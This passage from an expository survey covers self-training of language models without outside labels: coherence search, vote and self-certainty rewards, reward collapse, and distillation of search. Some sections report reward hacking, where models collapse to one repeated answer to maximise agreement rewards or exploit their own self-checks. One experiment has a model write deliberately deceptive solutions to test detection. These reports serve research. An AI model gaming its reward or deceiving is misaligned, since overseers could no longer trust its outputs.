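Qiu and colleagues use this to bound how misleading a test can be. Suppose a developer has N randomly chosen questions with correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies

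|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N labelled ones| ≤ √[ (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N ].

The δ term is positive because demanding more certainty (a smaller δ) must loosen the bound. If the answers take 50 bits to describe and δ is 5%, the two accuracies differ by at most 23 percentage points with 1,000 labels and at most 7 with 10,000.

This bound needs correct labels, which ICM doesn't have. Qiu and colleagues argue that the outside information comes from pretraining, since a model trained on a large part of what people have written already gives true answers a fairly high probability. They therefore call the whole process semi-supervised, even though the search for answers uses no labels. They also conjecture, from a heuristic argument, that maximising χ alone is roughly equivalent to balancing χ against accuracy on labelled data, provided the number of unlabelled questions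 is right.

Their main theorem is that, among all penalties based on description length, the one whose probabilities come from the closest available approximation to the true distribution of answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such approximation in practice. But they add that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others on typical problems, and that they haven't compared their penalty with others experimentally.

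According to the theory, the search may settle on answers that fit together but are false unless the model assigns the true set of answers a higher probability than a typical set sampled from the model. Qiu and colleagues think pretraining makes most coherent but false sets improbable, because they conflict with much of the model's training text. This is plausible for fringe theories but less reassuring for mistakes that most writers share, since a model of human text may well assign those a higher probability than the truth.

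### Early experiments

In their main test, Qiu and colleagues applied a version of Gibbs sampling to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model already fine-tuned as an assistant. The model answered 100 GSM8K problems repeatedly over 40 rounds, with some of its own earlier answers in the prompt. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on these problems and from about 30% to 40% on others. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% on the same dataset with a different prompt, so the procedure may only have recovered what a better prompt would have produced.

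Another experiment tested whether joint probability can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, then convincing solutions that were deliberately wrong. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned a higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But scoring the solutions in each group together raised the probability of the honest ones more, which suggests that false arguments fit together less well. It is unclear whether this method would also catch a model trained to deceive.

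Pushing joint probability too far caused problems. In early runs, the small Llama model sometimes collapsed onto a narrow range of answers that were consistent with one another but wrong, so the researchers drew half of the new answers without the evolving examples in the prompt. In a separate test, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones for 2,048 rounds. Its answers grew more alike until it wrote about science in the style of its emotional replies. When asked how photosynthesis works, its answer included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

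## Training on a model's own filtered reasoning

Labels such as "True" and "False" can teach a model to judge solutions, but to write better solutions it needs examples of good reasoning. People produce these slowly and at great expense, so developers often have the model write its own. They run a loop with four steps:

1. Give the model a question and sample one or more chains of reasoning, each a series of written steps that ends in an answer.
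2. Keep only the chains that pass a filter.
3. Fine-tune the model on the chains that remain.
4. Repeat with the new model.

What the model learns depends on the filter. If the developer kept every chain of reasoning, the model would only practise writing what it already writes. Some filters use correct answers from outside the model, while others use only agreement among the model's own samples.

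### Keeping chains that reach the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They kept each chain whose answer matched the known correct one. When the model got a question wrong, they let it try again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, because otherwise the question would add nothing to the training data. If the new chain reached that answer, they added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting.

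| Accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers, no reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Filtered chains | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Filtered chains, with hints after failures | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning to give answers directly.

This filter checks the answer but not the steps. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a worthless chain of reasoning passes about one time in five, and on yes-or-no questions it would pass half the time. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to collect more chains, the models got worse because more chains reached the right answer by bad reasoning. On addition problems, the model's written working became nonsense and its progress stalled. A developer therefore can't rely on this filter to produce coherent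 reasoning.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a similar method, ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and 64 programs for each task in APPS, a set of programming problems. They kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. The largest model gained 6.3 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. Training it on its own solutions also worked better than training it on solutions written by people, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions.

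Repeating the loop had mixed results. On MATH, accuracy reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, the second round made the model worse on new problems while its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect the model overfitted because APPS had only 2,342 training problems.

Both studies used an outcome reward, because people had supplied the right answers and the program tests. The results show that a model can learn from its own writing once that writing has been filtered using those answers and tests, but they don't show whether the model can do the filtering itself.

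### Letting the samples vote

Zelikman and colleagues suggested replacing right answers with the most common answer among several samples. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) did this with PaLM-540B, a Google model. The model wrote several chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all the chains that reached the most common answer. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023) used the same procedure for comparison but kept the chains that reached the right answer, which replaced the internal signal with an outcome reward.

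*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) also uses the responses that lose the vote. It trains the model to prefer a response with the most common answer over one with a less common answer, and gives more weight to pairs with a wider vote margin. Tied pairs have no effect. The winning answer's share of the vote rose with each round, and the paper suggests three possible causes. The model may have become more accurate, its responses may have become less varied, or it may have learned to give in one attempt the answer that a vote would have produced, though the last two don't guarantee better answers.

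A small calculation shows why a larger share of the vote proves so little. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among three samples is right if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 60%, the vote is right 64.8% of the time, but if p is 40%, it is right only 35.2% of the time. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to give each answer as often as the vote did, and the developer repeats the process.

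| Rounds of training | Right, starting from 60% | Right, starting from 40% | Two samples agree (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 54.4% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 68.4% |

The samples agree equally often in the two cases, so a developer who measured only agreement could not tell which model was improving.

The gap widens faster with more samples per vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the vote's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, provided that p is above 50%. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the vote if the wrong votes are split among the others.

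Average accuracy doesn't determine whether voting will help, either. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. If each question has two possible answers, a majority vote of three samples is right 97.2% of the time on the first half and 21.6% on the second. The average falls to 59.4%, and with unlimited samples it would fall to 50%. The effect of voting depends on how many questions there are for which the model's most common answer is right.

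Taking more samples from one model can't correct a mistake the model usually makes, but voting among different models might. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) had several models vote on each other's training answers, and found that the models did better on unfamiliar problems if each had trained on its own data rather than on a shared set.

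A vote on one question also doesn't depend on the answers to any other. Suppose a model says yes to "Will it rain tomorrow?" 60% of the time and yes to "Will it stay dry?" 60% of the time. If the two answers are sampled independently, they contradict each other 52% of the time. If training makes the model always give the winning answer, it will say yes to both questions and contradict itself every time. If it had said yes to the second question only 40% of the time, the same training would have cut contradictions from 48% to zero. Voting makes the model more self-consistent across samples in both cases, but more coherent only if the winning answers are compatible. This is the same as Goldstein's voting problem, except that training builds the contradiction into the model's weights.

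### Why filtering and reinforcement can give the same update

The first update to the weights in these fine-tuning methods can be the same as in reinforcement learning, where a reward makes a model's successful attempts more likely.

Let c be a chain of reasoning with its answer, and p_θ(c) the probability that a model with weights θ writes it. The reward R(c) is 1 if the filter would keep the chain and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward,

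J(θ) = Σ p_θ(c) R(c),

where the sum runs over all possible chains. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇p equals p ∇log p,

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(c) R(c) ∇log p_θ(c).

This sum is an average over the chains that the model writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling N of them. Chains with a reward of 0 drop out. If K chains remain, the two methods give

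- **policy gradient:** (1/N) × the sum of ∇log p_θ(c) over the K kept chains
- **fine-tuning:** (1/K) × the sum of ∇log p_θ(c) over the K kept chains

For a single question, the methods' updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. If 8 of 32 chains pass the filter, the fine-tuning gradient is four times as long, and a developer could cancel the difference by taking smaller steps. Across several questions, the methods may weight hard and easy questions differently.

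Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this link for their own method, which only approximates a policy gradient because it uses the model's most likely chain instead of random samples and takes many training steps on each batch. After the first step, the chains are out of date because the updated model would write different ones. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new chains from the latest model, while filtered fine-tuning finishes training on the old batch before drawing more. Singh and colleagues chose filtered fine-tuning because it is easier to run on very large models.

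Reinforcement learning also usually subtracts the average reward from each chain's reward. If a quarter of the chains succeed, a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25, so the update directly makes failures less likely. Subtracting the average reduces the noise but doesn't change the expected gradient, because the average of ∇log p_θ(c) over the model's chains is zero. The loop needs a filter for the same reason, since keeping every chain would give an update that averages to zero.

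### Two meanings of "non-reinforcement"

"Non-reinforcement" can therefore mean that a method uses no outcome rewards or that it doesn't update the weights by reinforcement learning. STaR uses outcomes, but not the usual reinforcement learning methods. TTRL, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses reinforcement learning without outcome rewards. It samples several responses to a question, gives a reward of 1 to those with the most common answer and 0 to the rest, and then takes a reinforcement learning step.

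Intuitor, another method from 2025, rewards a model's self-certainty instead of agreement. At each position in a response, self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next piece of text are from being equal:

Σ (1/V) log [ (1/V) / p(v) ],

where V is the number of possible pieces and p(v) is the probability of piece v. With only two pieces, the score is 0 when their probabilities are 50% and 50%, and about 0.51 when they are 90% and 10%. The reward is the average over the response.

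| Source of the signal | Fine-tuning on kept responses | Reinforcement learning or a preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers or tests | Zelikman and colleagues; Singh and colleagues | Ordinary training of reasoning models |
| Agreement among samples | *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* | *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*; TTRL |
| The model's own confidence | Keeping the responses the model finds most probable | Intuitor |

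OPCT, which trained a model to ignore hints, also belongs in the right-hand column, although its signal comes from a frozen copy of the model. The source of the signal determines which answers training favours. The update method mostly affects how much compute training takes, how stable it is and how far the model moves from its starting point.

### Early gains and late collapse

Rewards based on agreement can work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded those that gave the most common answer. For comparison, they ran the same training with rewards for correct answers (outcome training), and they tested both versions on new competition problems. With each of three training sets, majority-vote training at its peak roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on these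 problems. It matched outcome training with two of the sets. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached three quarters of the accuracy that outcome training eventually achieved.

The DAPO model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then plunged, while its reward jumped. It ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy maximizes the reward. If 60% of a model's samples give the most common answer, its average reward is 0.6, but a model that always answers "4" gets 1. That model's samples always agree with each other, even though it would say that 2 + 2 and 2 + 3 are both 4.

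He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings could prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same problems with five internal rewards and tuned each one separately. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

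| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote; self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses, since each extra word lowers the total probability |
| Two measures of low entropy (uncertainty about the next piece of text) | Repetitive text, which is easy to predict |

He and colleagues also prove that, under majority-vote rewards, a model will eventually give only its most common answer if that answer never changes and keeps gaining probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the previous model. If each round reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). When β is 1, an answer with 40% of the probability would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds,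 whether or not it was right. Real updates move only part of the way toward that trade-off.

In the limit, reinforcement learning on votes leaves the model writing only responses with the original winning answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. One round of filtered fine-tuning would produce the same result if the model fitted the kept responses perfectly, and a long run of reinforcement learning would then only take longer to reach it.

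But this theorem can't explain the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. It assumes that each question keeps its original winner, whereas a model that gives every question the same answer must have changed the winner on most of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that collapse comes from weights that affect many problems. A weight that pushes every answer towards the same value or format receives a signal from every problem, while a weight that affects only one problem receives a signal only from that one. The shared weight's signals may point in different directions at first, but once the model leans slightly towards one value, rewards on many problems can strengthen that lean at once. Collapse stopped when the researchers removed this shared direction from the model's output, and returned when they restored it. Collapse was also worse with larger training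 sets.

He and colleagues found the same effect of dataset size. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more always led the model to exploit the reward. Shafayat and colleagues likewise trained on a test of only 30 problems without a loss of accuracy. Once the model gives a stable answer to each of a few questions, further changes can add little to its reward.

Training on voted answers can help even when the votes are wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the most common answer was almost always wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on other problems. So some of the early gain can't come from learning the voted answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whole batches rather than single problems, and examines whether the errors in the rewards have a shared component. Errors without a shared component would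 push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out.

Some of the gain may also come from learning how to present an answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its own questions on a topic and learned from votes on the answers. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised accuracy to 82.6% and 55.3% respectively, so format could account for about 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations.

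### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several tests, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to choose the stopping point. This requires a little outside information, but they also tried two remedies that require none. In one, the original model produced all the voted answers before training, so later changes to the model couldn't alter its targets. Training was much more stable, and peak accuracy was about the same. In the other, they trained only on the third of the problems with the clearest votes, and saw no collapse in three passes through the data.

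He and colleagues propose choosing a model by how long it lasts under vote training before it collapses. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from outcome training. A developer would need right answers to run this test, although the researchers say otherwise, because they define the moment of collapse by how often the voted rewards match the true ones.

Results depend heavily on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that votes and self-certainty both failed under long training on most models. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in maths, stayed stable with votes, and it still collapsed with self-certainty. Early success with one family of models is therefore weak evidence that the method works in general.

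Other researchers change the reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines votes with self-certainty and reports more stable training and results close to those of outcome training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also has the model answer a rephrased version of each question, and uses votes across the two versions. Its votes stayed accurate on three Qwen models, while votes in ordinary vote training became much less accurate. *Co-rewarding* is more interesting for coherence because its reward depends on whether answers to related questions match.

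He and colleagues had some success using the relation between solving a problem and checking the solution. They asked models to combine given numbers into a calculation that reaches a target, then to judge whether their own solutions were right, which is much easier than finding them. The rewards became less accurate at around step 200 as the model exploited its own mistakes in checking, but then recovered, and the solutions kept improving. The accuracy of a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions rose from just above 60% to more than 80%. The researchers class this as an external reward because the check is a separate, easier task, but it is also an internal signal because the model itself gave the verdicts. The method can help only where a model is better at checking solutions than at finding them.

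### Outcome training that removes contradictions

Outcome rewards can make a model's answers to different questions contradict each other less, even when training doesn't check for contradictions. Chandak and colleagues found this when they trained forecasting models on how real events turned out. The mathematics of scoring forecasts probably explains why.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of p and its negation a probability of q, and the developer scores both forecasts by squared error, as the Brier score does. Subtracting half of the excess p + q − 1 from each would make them coherent. Whatever happens, the original forecasts have a total error that is higher than that of the corrected pair by

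(p + q − 1)² / 2.

Forecasts of 60% for rain and 60% for dry weather have a total squared error of 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52, whether or not it rains. Forecasts of 50% and 50% have a total of 0.50. Training on outcomes for both questions therefore slightly penalizes contradictory forecasts, even if the developer never compares the two answers. More generally, the best possible forecasts are the true probabilities given what the model knows, and those are coherent.

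Voting on each question separately includes no such penalty, so it can turn 60% and 60% into two contradictory certainties. Shafayat et al. and He et al. measured accuracy and agreement among samples, but not contradictions between related questions. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on outcomes and another on votes, then run the same consistency checks on both.

### What sharpening can and cannot add

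A model can't gain information about the world by reading its own writing. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that internal signals can still improve the model because it may already contain good responses that it has trouble producing. They use the term "sharpening" for shifting a model towards the responses it scores most highly. The score can be any measure the model computes for itself, but most of their theory uses the log-probability of the whole response.

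For example, suppose a model begins a response with "A" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those responses has a probability of 20%. It begins with "B" the other 40% of the time and then continues the same way 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely word at each step starts with "A" and misses the most likely response. Finding that response can require a huge search when responses are long, but scoring an existing response is easy. Sharpening does the search during training so that the model can later give the result without searching.

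The chess models that outplayed the people they imitated are a simple example of sharpening, since lowering the temperature is a rough way to sharpen a model without training. So the lack of new information doesn't by itself keep a model at the human level if its most probable answers are better than its typical ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and picked the most probable response. This was often more accurate than picking the most likely word at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on responses chosen this way also improved them.

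On any single question, sharpening mostly strengthens an existing preference. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using its own confidence as the reward. Its main answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one, with no change in correctness on the other 22. For vote training, a natural ceiling on each question is the accuracy the original model would reach by voting. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim as getting the accuracy of a vote from a single response.

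Accuracy can rise somewhat above that ceiling because the model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit it learns from one may help with another. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on a test's questions without their answers, its votes became slightly more accurate. They also picked six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers and trained the original model on each one separately. Even so, training on these single problems taught the model to solve two others it had previously got wrong.

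A filter also can't keep a good response that the model never samples. If the model writes a particular response 1% of the time, 50 samples have about a 40% chance of including it, but if it writes the response one time in a million, the chance falls to about 0.005%. Huang and colleagues prove that filtered fine-tuning needs the original model to give good responses enough probability, a condition they call coverage. In theory, reinforcement learning can work without coverage if it deliberately explores unlikely responses, because the original model can still score them.

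Outcome filters have the same problem, which is why Zelikman and colleagues added hints. GPT-J at first got less than 1% of two-digit additions right, so it produced almost nothing to keep. With the right answers as hints, it could write the working that led to them, and after one round of training it solved 32% without hints. A developer who doesn't have the right answers needs another way to find responses that the model rarely writes.

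## Distilling search into a model

A program that looks ahead can find good answers that its neural network would rarely give on its own. In a board game, it can try a move, follow the resulting play and discover that the move works. If a developer then trains the network to choose that move immediately, the next search starts from better suggestions. Researchers call this distillation, which means training a network to produce immediately the answers that a slower process reached. Here the slower process is a search that uses the network itself, so the network learns from an improved version of its own play.

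### A network that learns from its own search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the loop expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Their "apprentice" is a network that picks moves without looking ahead, and their "expert" is a search that the apprentice guides. Each round has four steps:

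1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position.
3. The developer trains a new apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the next expert.

The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from a position. Each simulation favours moves that have done well so far, that the network rates highly or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The program then trains the network to predict the share of simulations that began with each move.

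*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which runs 800 simulations per move during training. Here is an invented position with three legal moves, where a value of 1 means a certain win and −1 means a certain loss.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
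| Simulations | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Share of simulations | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Average value of the positions that follow | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The network preferred A, but the search found better positions after B and spent most of its simulations there. Training then lowers

−Σ π(a) log p(a),

where π(a) is the share of simulations that began with move a and p(a) is the network's probability for it. This loss is 1.19 before training and falls to its minimum, 0.74, if the network learns to give 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The next search from this position would start with 75% on B and could look further into what follows it.

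Anthony and colleagues also tried a target that keeps only the winning move, as a majority vote does. Networks trained on the two targets predicted the expert's move about equally often, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is the usual rating scale for chess and similar games.) Training on shares penalises the network less for confusing two nearly equal moves, so it can focus the network's learning on positions where the choice matters.

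The first expert searched without a network, using 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice trained on it played about as well without any search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of games against the original expert, whereas doubling the original expert's simulations won only 56%. Apprentices from later rounds beat experts from earlier ones. The final system won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 iterations per move, and 59% when MoHex used ten times as many.

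### Why successive values come to agree

AlphaZero's network also gives each position a value v, its prediction of the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the full loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

Every position in a game gets the same result, z, as its training target, seen from the side of the player to move. The model therefore learns from the same result for consecutive positions, which pulls their values together.

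During training, AlphaZero picks moves in proportion to their simulation counts, so in the example it plays B three quarters of the time. If the last row of the table gives the true average results, then the average result from the original position is

0.125 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.125 × (−0.2) = 0.25.

In general, a network that predicts average results perfectly must satisfy

v(position) = Σ π(a) v(position after a),

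with all values seen from the same player's side. This is the martingale condition that Kim and colleagues imposed on a model's repeated answers, since the value can change after a move but should not change on average. Under the network's old move probabilities the correct value would have been −0.02. Better moves therefore change what the position is worth, and the values have to catch up. As the search settles on B, the correct value approaches 0.4, the value after the best move.

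A real network satisfies the equation only roughly. The equation also doesn't relate positions that never follow one another, such as a board and its mirror image. This may be one reason why Leela Chess Zero, an engine that builds on AlphaZero, still evaluates some such positions inconsistently.

Successive values can also agree without the network learning anything about chess. A network that rated every position 0 would satisfy the equation, as would one that had wins and losses the wrong way round. Both are ruled out because the rules of chess fix the score of every final position. Suppose one position leads with equal probability to a win, worth 1, or to a second position from which the game is always drawn. The second position must be worth 0, so the first must be worth 0.5. Working backwards like this fixes the value of every position for a given way of playing.

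### The outcome reward in self-play

AlphaZero learned chess without human games or advice about strategy. After nine hours of training and 44 million games against itself, it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. Its training used an outcome reward, the result of each game, so its success doesn't show how far a system can get by agreeing with itself. This reward comes from the rules of chess, not from the network, and a program can apply those rules to millions of games with very little computation.

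Only the value half of the loss uses game outcomes directly, but outcomes also affect the move probabilities. These learn from the network's own search, which relies on values learned from results and gives an exact score to any finished game it reaches. The early versions of expert iteration for Hex make this clearer. Their networks learned only to copy the search, but each simulation in that search played on to the end of the game and recorded who had won. Outcomes therefore still influenced the training, even though the loss function didn't include them.

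### Copying a finished searcher

A student model distilled from a search that already works needs no results of its own. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human chess games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

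Their tournament shows how much strength search adds. All figures are Elo ratings from games among the programs.

| | Network without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer, and the Stockfish it learned from | 2299 | 2711 |

The transformer is a strong player, but it is rated 412 points below its teacher and would score only about 9% against it. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with search, and it can't have memorised them because nearly all the puzzle positions were new to it. *Stop Regressing* (2024) attributes part of that puzzle performance to a better loss function, which treats nearby winning chances as similar instead of as unrelated categories.

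The transformer, with some help from Stockfish, reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. In completely winning positions, it rated several moves at nearly 100% and switched between them. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, but because it did not plan from one move to the next, it risked starting one route and then switching to the other. It was right that each of those moves was winning, but it could still fail to win by playing them in sequence. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five all looked certain to win.

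They doubt that a student of this kind will do much better than its teacher. Expert iteration avoids this limit by building a new, stronger teacher from each student. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) does part of this by training language models on 54.3 billion Stockfish estimates for chess and then using search to choose the final move.

### Splitting questions into smaller ones

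Most questions don't end in a win or a loss, so a language model needs some other process that produces better answers than it gives alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one called iterated amplification. A person receives a question, breaks it into smaller questions, gives these to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful the next time. The paper describes the method as close to expert iteration but without an external reward function.

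They tested it on five artificial tasks, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many shuffles. The program splits eight shuffles into four followed by another four:

σ⁸(x) = σ⁴(σ⁴(x)),

where σ(x) is the position of item x after one shuffle. Training on these combined answers makes the model's answer about eight shuffles agree with its answers about four, much as AlphaZero's values come to agree across moves. The single shuffle plays the part of the finished game, because the program can always look up the right answer to it. The program also returns a question mark when the smaller answers are inconsistent or inconclusive.

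Errors can grow along the chain. Suppose the model is right about two shuffles 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it copies each combined answer perfectly. It would then be right about four shuffles 98% of the time, eight shuffles 96% of the time, and 32 shuffles 85% of the time. In the experiments, the model lagged slightly behind the combined answers at each stage, but it still learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

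I think iterated amplification comes closer than AlphaZero to training without outcome rewards, because nobody tells the model whether its final answer was right. But it still depends on outside information. The experiments supplied a correct way of splitting each question into smaller ones and correct answers to the smallest. In the intended use, a person's judgment would provide this information. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two plans for a public transport system, which requires someone to decide how to weigh cost against usefulness. They say their experiments don't show whether people can split up such questions well. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version in which the person and the model's copies also oversee the model as it trains.

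### Turning written reasoning into direct answers

A language model can also improve on its first answer by writing out its reasoning. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train those improvements into Llama-2-70B-chat. They ran a slow method on questions without known answers, threw away the intermediate text and fine-tuned the model to give the final answer directly. To filter out bad answers, they either took a majority vote among several samples or changed the question in a way that shouldn't change the answer, dropping the question if it did.

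| Task | Slow method | Direct answer, before | Slow method's score | Direct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of two words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Follow a series of coin flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer despite a user's biased remark | Remove the bias first | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge which of two responses is better | Score several criteria separately | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
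| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Write out the steps | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

(The judging scores show how often the model agreed with people. The first maths score comes from a prompt with eight worked examples that gave answers only.)

The filter accounts for much of the student's apparent lead over its teacher on the last-letter task. Training on the model's direct answers, filtered by the same kind of vote, raised accuracy to 69.5%. Training on the slow method's unfiltered answers gave 87.5%. On the coin flips, training on filtered direct answers didn't help at all, so the gain there must have come from the rephrasing.

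Only the judging task bears on coherence, because a judge should prefer the same response whichever it reads first. Yu and colleagues kept for training only the pairs on which the slow method did so. The share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 56.7% for direct answers to 30.4% with the slow method and 12.2% after distillation. On MT-bench, a second set of conversations, not used in training, it fell from 80.9% to 21.1% and then 9.1%. Chua and colleagues' training against biased hints had barely changed this sensitivity to order. The distilled judge also agreed with people more often, which matters because a judge could become consistent just by always preferring the longer response. It wrote only four tokens (words or pieces of words) per verdict, compared with about 2,000 for the slow method.

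Here, only the vote and the swapped order take the place of the rules of chess. Both are internal signals, so this is closer to training without outside information than anything in chess, although people still chose the slow methods and decided that order shouldn't matter.

Maths was the exception, because the student learned almost nothing even though 57% of Yu and colleagues' training answers were right. A calculation that takes several steps may not fit into the fixed amount of computation a model does before its first word. There were also only 7,461 training examples, compared with billions for the chess transformer, so it's hard to say which limit mattered more. Later models may do better. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that models trained to reason at length can solve hard problems with very little written reasoning, whereas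 ordinary language models' performance collapses when they have to rely on their own reasoning.

### Teaching the search itself

A developer can also train a model to write out the intermediate steps instead of removing them. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this for Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Simple solver programs searched for solutions, and the researchers wrote out each search as text, including the dead ends and the points where the solver turned back. Only 57% of the 500,000 searches reached a correct solution, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Even so, a model trained on them from scratch solved problems with 25% higher accuracy than one trained only on the shortest correct solutions, which contain no examples of recovering from a bad step.

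In Countdown, arithmetic serves as the rules, since anyone can check whether a calculation reaches the target. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) uses more outside help. It inserts the steps of a known best solution into the model's own searches as intermediate goals, then fine-tunes the model on the resulting searches.

In on-policy self-distillation, which researchers developed for language models over the past year, the teacher does no searching. It is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, often a worked solution. *VASPO* (2026) gives the standard form. The student writes a response without the extra information, and training lowers

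the average over t of D(qₜ, pₜ),

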